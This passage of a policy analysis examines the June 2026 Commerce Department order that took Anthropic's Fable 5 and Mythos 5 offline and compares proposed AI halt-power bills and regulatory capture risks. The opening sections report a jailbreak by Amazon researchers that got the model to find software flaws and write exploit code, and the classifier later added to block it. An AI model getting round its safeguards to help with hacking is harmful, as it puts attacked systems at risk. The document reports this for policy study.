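The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk limited who could use its AI for defense work. In June 2026, while that dispute was still in court, the Commerce Department cut off all access to two of the company's models. This is the closest the United States has come to using a standby halt power. A Cabinet secretary cited national security to stop a released model about a day after hearing of a flaw in it, then lifted the restriction 18 days later.

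### The shutdown on 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend their systems. The public got Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to block hacking tasks. On Thursday, officials heard that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

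The two sides describe the next day differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

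The order was an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" to export either model anywhere or to transfer it to any "foreign person". That term covered most foreign citizens living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

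Lutnick apparently intended the order to take the models offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called him that night after realising that they would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Lutnick had acted at President Trump's direction.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department regularly uses is-informed letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the June 2026 letter unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

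Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia, and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two problems with this legal basis. The regulation covers a short list of countries, but the letter applied to citizens of every foreign country. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count, but only if the technology is "released" to that person, and a customer who types a question into Fable gets an answer without ever seeing the model's weights. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

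In the government's defense, access alone may leak some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train a copy on the replies. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) points out that some replies might also count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible, whereas Charlie Bullock of LawAI said the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

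### Amazon's warning

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a scheduled call on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day and added that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon. The company said only that governments often ask it about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Axios reported that at least five other firms also called officials.

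Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, played down Amazon's role when he testified to a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself. Both accounts could be true, since a call can prompt an evaluation, but the department would have had only about a day to do one.

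The two sides also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon's researchers got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them completed it. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not a neutral choice, but few other outside commentators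 had read it.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers reached Washington on Sunday 14 June. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's AI testing office considered its first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests.

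On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

In his final letter, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He also said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change", according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

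Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further. The company promised to let officials test important models and their safeguards before release, share news of serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended work it had been doing for nearly two years, and it had long wanted government testing. But it made these promises while Fable was offline, so they are weak evidence of what it would have offered freely. They also apply to models that didn't exist yet, and a threat to bring back the controls remains.

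### Evidence of a security motive

Officials were worried about Mythos before Amazon found anything. Herrera and Nolan write that the Washington Post reported the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off the telecoms company's access when asked.

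*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the June order. That would fit the reason Lutnick gave in his letter. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026) describes that reason as a fear that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic said officials never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

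The government also had a reason to treat Anthropic differently from its rivals. An official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. This partly counters Anthropic's point that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do. If a safeguard fails on a stronger model, the next request might produce something that weaker models cannot. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had not exposed any such ability.

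Officials' later actions also look more like an effort to solve a problem than a campaign to ruin a company. They tested Anthropic's changes and lifted the controls in less than three weeks. OpenAI was under pressure too, since its restricted release of GPT-5.6 came on the day officials partly restored Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

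### Evidence of a punitive motive

Much of what officials told reporters was about Anthropic's manner and other things that don't affect how dangerous a model is. "They screwed us," one said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough if nobody could make the models jailbreak-proof. Officials were also annoyed that Anthropic had turned to a security expert whom they saw as a "radical Democrat".

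The Pentagon dispute is another reason to suspect a pretext. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. But Lutnick issued the order, so Hegseth's reaction is weak evidence of Lutnick's motive. A White House official and Sacks both said the two disputes were unrelated.

Lutnick's stated ground also fits poorly with what he did. A fear of Chinese and Russian spies does not explain why a Canadian engineer at Anthropic had to stop using Fable, or why Lutnick wanted the model offline for Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* inferred that officials wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export law to do it. If so, the stated reason was at best incomplete. But an official who sincerely feared the jailbreak, and had no halt law to use, might have done the same.

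The public evidence best fits a mixed motive. Officials seem to have worried about the model and also wanted to punish Anthropic for not taking their worry seriously. They told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and sources said the government had warned that Fable would be the first test of the president's June executive order on AI. The executive order's testing programme was supposedly voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they did not follow it. Penalising a company for ignoring a safety warning can serve a security purpose, but it also makes the company's fate depend on how deferential it is. Anthropic says that it never refused to fix the problem and that it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable.

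### What the missing reasons would have settled

Lutnick did not publish the letter, but journalists obtained copies. The letter does not set out the facts behind the alleged risk. A White House official said the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. It is still unclear what the government had tested before it sent the letter, whether it had tried the same technique on rival models, and how much the South Korean case mattered.

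Four members of Congress asked Lutnick about most of this on 18 June. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted and who would decide. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu signed it five weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The letter asks whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling emerging technology. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

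More evidence about the order could have made one explanation much more likely, though it would not have proved anyone's motive. If the NSA had shown before 5 p.m. on 12 June that the jailbreak could produce a serious attack, it would be hard to believe that the order was mainly a punishment. Security would be hard to accept as the main reason if the department had found the same problem in a rival's model that day and done nothing.

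### The same facts under the three proposals

The table applies each proposal to what was publicly known on 12 June, assuming that both models are above the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold.

| | What happened | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Judge first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the trigger met? | The department published no standard | Arguably, for a provisional order | Almost certainly not | Doubtful under Anthropic's draft |
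| What would officials have written? | A licence requirement, without supporting facts | The preliminary basis, the restrictions and the rescission criteria | An order proportionate to the incident, with no criteria for lifting it | A petition with evidence |
| Who would have seen it? | Anthropic, then the press through leaks | Anthropic, and four committees by 15 June | Anthropic, which would warn users where practicable | The judge and Anthropic, and the public unless sealed |
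| When could a court have acted? | From the first day, on limited grounds | On most claims, only after a final order | From the first day | Before the halt |

The flaws described in Amazon's report fall far short of the mass casualties or $1 billion in damage that the FRONTIER Act's trigger requires. To use the bill, Lutnick would have had to argue that somebody could soon widen the jailbreak and reach the full abilities of Mythos. That argument is speculative, but a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, so he could probably have issued one. A final order would have been harder to justify.

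Anthropic would have replied that other models gave the same help, and the bill does not clearly settle whether that defence would succeed. Its trigger covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic, because anyone could use GPT-5.5. But the bill separately excludes information that people can already get from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). That wording suggests the drafters did not want one developer to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to another's.

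The bill would have made the order's paperwork much clearer, so Anthropic would have known on the first evening what to change and what would end the order. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign employees might shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the model. A narrower order under the bill could have let them keep working.

The public would have gained less at first, because the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders. Under the bill, the Secretary must publish a redacted version of any decision to lift an order in whole or in part, so the first official document would have followed the partial release on 26 June, two weeks into the shutdown.

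The shutdown would have ended before most legal claims could reach a judge. A provisional order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July. Even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 13 June, Lutnick would have had until 13 July to decide it. He could have avoided ordinary court review by lifting the order on 30 June without issuing a final one.

The FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic a much better explanation for the order than existing law did, but probably slower access to a court. The Export Control Reform Act rules out ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, but courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory powers. Anthropic could therefore have filed a retaliation claim on the first night, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would probably have had to wait for a final order. A company called Legion Legaltech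 sued over the directive in Washington on 23 June.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had no incident to act on. Nobody had died, no model had resisted a shutdown, and Amazon's work looks like the structured testing that the bill excludes. The jailbroken model's goal came from the person typing the requests, which weakens any argument that the model had escaped control by pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. This result is good if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, but if officials were right about the danger, they would have had to wait until somebody used the jailbreak before they could act.

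Under Anthropic's draft bill, the department would have gone to the judge with about a day's worth of evidence, and Anthropic would have shown the judge Haiku 4.5 doing the same thing. The department would probably have lost, or Fable would have stayed online while the department gathered more evidence. Under the quicker procedure modelled on temporary restraining orders, a judge could have stopped Fable that Friday evening and held a full hearing by 26 June. The official who signed the sworn statement would have had to say whether the danger was the jailbreak, Chinese access or both. Anthropic and the judge would have had a dated account of the government's reasons, even if parts were classified.

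### The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause

None of these safeguards helps if officials can send another export letter instead. Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act tries to prevent that. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model for presenting an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure, which the Office of Rep. Trahan calls "the exclusive means" for such restrictions. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. A developer could sue immediately over an action that broke this rule, because the bill's bar on early review covers only provisional orders.

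The clause's weakness is that it depends on the official's reason for acting. It applies only if an action has the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model and the official took it, "in whole or in substantial part", on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter already reads as though it relies on the danger of diversion, meaning that a product may end up with a hostile foreign user. An official who cites that danger can argue that it is a different ground.

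A defender of the clause could reply that it leaves less room for pretext than it seems, because the phrase "purpose or effect" would stop an official from claiming that a licence rule limits only exports. The June letter took Fable away from Americans, and Lutnick reportedly said that this was the goal. But the phrase concerns what an action does, so applying it would not establish why the official took that action.

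"In substantial part" is more useful because it covers mixed reasons. Anthropic could have pointed out that officials demanded the shutdown over a jailbreak, and that Sacks had talked about a cyber weapon. It could have argued that officials fear diversion largely because of what foreign hackers might do with a model, which may be the same catastrophe the bill describes. This argument would have had a good chance on the June facts. It would be weaker if the government said it feared only spying, since a foreign service can steal secrets without killing anyone or destroying anything.

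A judge would also have to decide whether "ground" means the reason an official gives or the official's real reason. If it means the stated reason, a lawyer can avoid the clause by wording the letter carefully. If it means the real reason, the developer needs evidence of it. Officials supplied that evidence in June, as in the Pentagon dispute, by talking freely in public and to reporters.

The clause has other gaps. It would not apply if an official admitted to worrying about hacking but said that the danger was not yet imminent, or that the damage would stay below $1 billion. Export law would then remain available, so officials would have more freedom to use older laws against smaller dangers than against the largest ones. The clause also would not apply if a developer proved that the Secretary acted only out of dislike, because that would show that catastrophic risk was not the ground.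 The developer would need a retaliation claim instead.

Congress could close most of these gaps by basing the rule on an order's effect rather than its stated reason. Any order that took a released model away from customers in the United States because of what the model can do would have to go through section 8. Export law would still cover sending weights abroad and serving particular foreign customers. The June letter would have failed this test. The drawback is that the government may have good reasons short of a catastrophe to cut off a model quickly. If it learned that Chinese intelligence officers were using Fable through American accounts, and Anthropic could not tell which accounts were theirs, the Secretary would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk before cutting off the model.

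## Whether competitors can steer a halt power

The warning that reportedly led to the June shutdown came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. A rival developer could have given the same warning and profited. Regulatory capture is therefore a risk even when the Secretary has no grudge against any developer.

### What capture is and how to prove it

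In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because governments can pay them subsidies, fix prices, hold back substitutes and keep out new competitors. Stigler noted that the US airline regulator had not let in a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. The few firms that gain a lot from such rules will organise to get them, but most consumers won't organise to stop them because each loses only a few dollars.

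A halt power fits this theory only partly. It can remove a competitor for months, which no firm could lawfully do alone. But Stigler was mainly describing industries that act together against outsiders. A halt would often set one rich developer against another, and Alder's lobbyists could counter Birch's.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules can attract sincere support. Baptists backed laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers liked the same laws because they could sell whiskey while the stores were shut. The two groups could support the same law without ever meeting. Similarly, a safety group that fears a catastrophe and a developer that wants its rival halted could support the same order, and the safety group could still be right about the danger even if the developer profited.

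Regulatory capture is easy to allege, but Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a high standard for proving it in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser should give a defensible account of what the public interest requires, show that policy shifted away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted in ways that could plausibly have caused it. They also point out that firms can capture a regulator to weaken it. A developer with a dangerous model may work much harder to prevent a halt of its own model than to arrange a halt of a competitor's.

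### Supplying the evidence

Section 4(g) of the FRONTIER Act text before the U.S. House would create a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or a loss of control. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a frontier developer but could ignore reports from the public. The section does not limit developers to reporting on their own models, so Birch could use the channel to report Alder. Its report would be more certain to be reviewed than one from an independent researcher with the same facts.

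If the Secretary relied on Birch's report, Alder would see it at the hearing. But the report might only prompt the department to run its own test. The Secretary could then rely on the test alone, and Alder might never learn why the department had tested its model and not Birch's. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, but Birch could leave out its own model's flaw.

The AI Kill Switch Act is harder for Birch to exploit, because a frightening test result is not a covered incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security must also consult other officials, who could question the story.

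### Setting the size thresholds

The FRONTIER Act uses revenue tests to decide which developers must be audited, but not which can be halted. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. Only the very largest developers need a licensed verifier, an outside organisation that judges whether their safeguards are adequate. The halt power in Section 8 covers any developer that has trained or begun training a frontier model, so the Secretary could halt a start-up that no verifier had examined.

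Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, so large developers cannot persuade officials to bring smaller rivals under the rules. Birch could still ask for a higher computing threshold that would exempt its next model from the halt power. Any increase would need public notice and comment and could not take effect for 180 days, which would give Alder time to object. The ban on lowering thresholds also creates a safety risk, because if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing, officials could not extend the law to cover them.

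Competitors could also target the definition of a frontier model, which counts the computing used in the original training run as well as in later fine-tuning. A start-up that adapts somebody else's very large open model might therefore count as a frontier developer, even if it uses little computing itself. The wording is unclear, and an established developer would have a reason to argue for the broad reading.

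Thresholds matter more in the AI Kill Switch Act, where they determine who can receive an order. That bill, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, requires the Secretary to update its definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses and the needs of national security, and may consider anything else that seems relevant. Companies near a threshold would therefore have a reason to lobby every year. Coverage could also change without an update, because the bill measures computing at its market price. A model that cost $120 million to train could fall below the $100 million threshold as prices dropped, without becoming any safer.

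### Choosing and staffing the verifiers

Each very large developer would hire its own verifier. The FRONTIER Act bars ordinary auditors from having a financial interest in a client, and bars clients from tying payment to results. For verifiers, whose findings can lead directly to a halt, the Act leaves most of the detail on conflicts of interest and funding to regulations. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the verifiers' independence.

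A verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. But it can lose its licence if a model it verified proves inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. It is also immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. A cautious verifier therefore risks little by finding that Alder's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must then refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. If Birch's verifier is less cautious about the same flaw, the Secretary will hear only about Alder, even though nobody has tried to favour Birch.

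Birch could gain influence more directly through appointments. Expert panels would advise on which verifiers get and keep licences, and the bill sets no independence rule for panel members. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation and could pick a former Birch executive. Federal ethics rules would probably keep that person out of Birch's own cases for a time, but they apply less clearly to an order against Alder, where Birch is not a party.

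The Under Secretary could correct some of this unevenness under section 5(h), which allows an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time. After a referral against Alder, officials could probably order the same test for Birch, but they would not have to. The AI Kill Switch Act has no verifiers for rivals to influence, but their absence would also leave the department with less outside expertise.

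### Negotiating the terms of release

Before writing the rescission criteria that the FRONTIER Act requires, the Secretary may ask Birch what fix would work, and Birch may honestly recommend the safeguard it already uses. If Alder would need four months to build that safeguard but two weeks to build a different one, Birch gains three and a half months of weaker competition.

Alder has a good answer under Section 8(g), which requires the Secretary to lift the order once the danger has passed, even if Alder has not met the stated criteria. Alder could therefore propose the two-week fix and get a decision within 14 days. The AI Kill Switch Act requires no criteria, so the terms would be open to private bargaining, as they were in June, when Anthropic made promises about models that didn't yet exist.

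### Evidence from tariff exemptions

In 2018 the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers apply for exemptions, one product at a time. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided the applications with little outside oversight. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether political ties affected these decisions. Of 52,747 applications, they analyzed the 7,015 they could match to publicly traded companies with complete data. The office had approved 14.6% of these.

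The study measured political ties by lobbying and by donations from company political action committees in the 2016 election cycle. Since that was two years before the tariffs, the companies were probably not trying to buy exemptions. A probit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, adjusted for company finances, industry, type of product and round of applications:

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in the chance of approval |
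|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying expenditure | +2.15 percentage points |

The changes linked to donations are about a quarter of the average approval rate. They are also large relative to the amounts donated. For a median-sized company in the sample, one standard deviation of Republican donations is roughly $52,000.

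The penalty for giving to Democrats is the most revealing result. Companies that lobby may do better because they give officials useful information, but that would not explain why companies that donated to the opposition did worse. The donation results also held when Fotak and colleagues compared companies within the same state, left out the industries that give most to Republicans and adjusted for employment. The lobbying result was no longer statistically significant in those tests.

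Companies choose whether to donate, so some unmeasured difference between them could still explain part of the pattern the study found. One control variable also looks wrong. The paper states that products in China's strategic industries almost never won exemptions, but in its own averages they make up 62% of approvals and only 35% of rejections. This probably doesn't undermine the donation results, which barely change without that variable. The findings also come from a single administration, as a Cato Institute brief on the study points out.

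Fotak and colleagues then ran a similar analysis on steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department handled those exemptions, with public comments and oversight by an inspector general. Across 14,671 requests, about 89% of them successful, neither donations nor lobbying predicted approval. That is encouraging, but the two programmes differed in too many ways to credit the inspector general with the result. That office had warned in 2019 of possible improper influence in the steel process too. The stated criteria did predict the decisions, but the study measured those criteria partly by the number of public objections to a request. Domestic steelmakers filed many of these objections, so competitors may have influenced decisions through a channel that the rules gave them.

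Halts resemble the China exemptions in that an executive agency decides case by case, under criteria that leave room for judgement. A halt would be easier to abuse in one respect, because it can single out one developer. An exemption covered every importer of the product, so officials could not help a friend without also helping its competitors. Abuse of halts would also be harder to detect, because a handful of cases is far too few for a regression. But halting a famous model would attract much more scrutiny than exempting parts for a charcoal grill, and the Secretary would have to allege a possible catastrophe. The study is good evidence that this kind of discretion can follow political ties, but it can't be used to estimate how often halts would, and it did not measure rivals' ability to persuade officials.

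### Whether Anthropic is seeking capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House AI czar until March 2026 and still advises the president. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing". Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*.

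Sacks argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would drive out start-ups and open models. According to Kahn, he also expects a licensing agency to create long queues and handicap the United States against China. The economics behind the first claim is sound. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, at its August rate of $65 billion a year, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $50 million a year.

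Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies down and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. Kahn agrees with him, noting that restaurants face safety rules and still compete fiercely. This is a good answer to the claim that any regulation means capture. But a rule can restrict the company that proposed it and still hurt rivals more, so the details of the exemptions matter.

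In October, Sacks criticised one of those details, the threshold of 10^25 operations above which Anthropic's draft bill treats a model as a frontier model. He warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training at Anthropic's threshold would then cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford, while training at the FRONTIER Act's threshold would cost about $140 million. Sacks therefore has a point, at least about the computing threshold taken by itself.

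The charge remains unproven by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Anthropic did act, by writing and circulating a bill. But people disagree about which threshold would serve the public, Congress has not adopted Anthropic's, and the evidence of intent is mostly that the company might benefit. Safety advocates make nearly the opposite complaint, that the draft would make halts too difficult. Both criticisms could be right, because an established developer might benefit from testing rules it can easily afford and a halt power that officials can rarely use against it.

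Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants more regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to giving Anthropic, the company winning the race, so much say over its pace. That objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a slowdown tends to preserve the leader's position. OpenAI's proposals raise a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI had specified the override of state laws much more fully than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors. Whoever decides those details will have a lot of influence over who gets halted.

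### The antitrust suit

On 12 September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for a waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He argued that product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, already disciplines them.

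On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly can harm customers much as a price-fixing cartel does. But the subscribers will need evidence of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own even to start a case. The companies can also argue that they were asking for government action. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), antitrust law has generally protected companies that lobby for laws, even laws that would hurt their rivals.

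That protection would also cover Birch if it lobbied the Secretary to halt Alder's model, unless its petition was a sham. Antitrust law therefore does little to stop a rival from steering a halt through officials. It may do more when the rival works through private verifiers. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that steel companies were not engaged in protected lobbying when they packed a private association's meeting with new members to keep plastic pipe out of its electrical code.

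### Who gains from a 90-day halt

Suppose Alder earns $300 million a month from its model, Birch $200 million and a third developer, Cedar, $100 million. The Secretary halts Alder's model for 90 days, which costs it $900 million in sales. Half of that spending moves to Birch and a quarter to Cedar, and the remaining customers do without a model.

Birch gains $450 million from a halt. If a file on Alder's flaw costs $5 million to prepare and has a 10% chance of causing a halt, Birch can expect to gain $45 million from sending it. Sending the file is therefore worthwhile even if Birch considers the flaw trivial.

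Now suppose the department must run the same test on every comparable model and treat the results alike. Birch's model has the same flaw, so the department halts it too. Cedar's model passes, and Cedar gains half of the sales its rivals lose.

| | Department tests only Alder's model | Department tests all three models |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Loses $900 million | Loses $900 million |
| Birch | Gains $450 million | Loses $600 million |
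| Cedar | Gains $225 million | Gains $750 million |

If Birch knows about its own flaw, sending the file now has an expected cost of $65 million, including preparation. If Birch is unsure, sending the file is worthwhile only when Birch's model has less than about a 38% chance of failing. Birch could also fix its model first, which would at least give the public one safer model.

The rule's serious drawback is that it discourages Birch from reporting a dangerous flaw that both models share. Congress could reduce this problem by giving every developer with the flaw the same few days to repair it before a halt, whoever reported it. This would work only if the halt could safely be delayed that long.

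Cedar gains most when both rivals fail, so it would have a new reason to lobby officials for a definition of "comparable" that exempts its own model from the test. The department should therefore define the term by measured abilities before any case arises.

Neither bill contains such a rule, but the FRONTIER Act could accommodate one. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must already use any published risk-assessment methods to evaluate the accused developer's model. Congress could require the Secretary to publish those methods and apply them to comparable models too. The Secretary could still issue a provisional order first if the danger was urgent. Birch might then take $225 million of Alder's business in 45 days, but it would lose $600 million if its own model failed the test and the Secretary halted it for 90 days.

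## Whether temporary emergency powers end

The FRONTIER Act limits each final order to 90 days but lets the Secretary keep renewing it. A rival that gains from a halt gains more with each renewal. Under two older American laws, national emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them, and many emergency orders to power plants expire after 90 days unless the Energy Department does.

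### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s Senator Charles Mathias discovered that the government was fighting in Vietnam partly under an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 for the Korean War. A Senate committee found three more old emergencies still in force. A History.com article by Little lists them as Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 banking emergency and two that Richard Nixon had declared. Together the four gave the president hundreds of powers, including the power to seize property and restrict travel. No law required anyone to check whether the country still needed them.

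Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to end existing emergencies and set rules for new ones. The president must publish a declaration and specify which laws he will use, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). An emergency ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

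These rules have mostly failed, according to Elizabeth Goitein's Senate testimony, *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (2024). Goitein, who studies emergency powers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, said that renewal was supposed to be the exception but had become the default. Congress should have held more than 90 six-monthly reviews by the time she testified, but before 2019 its members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency.

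That one resolution may have worked. In September 2005 President George W. Bush used an emergency declaration to suspend minimum wage rules for rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina. A Democratic congressman introduced a resolution that would have forced a vote, and Bush, who was also under pressure from members of his own party, revoked the declaration before the vote. A president may choose to end an emergency rather than have his allies defend it in public.

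### How Congress lost its veto

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency more easily, by a concurrent resolution, which needs only simple majorities in both chambers and does not go to the president. The Supreme Court removed that option in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the House had used a law that let either chamber, acting alone, overrule a decision to let someone facing deportation stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. That reasoning also ruled out ending emergencies by concurrent resolution, because the president is never presented with one.

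In 1985 Congress began requiring a joint resolution to end an emergency, and the president can veto that resolution. The president will often be the one who declared the emergency, and overriding his veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

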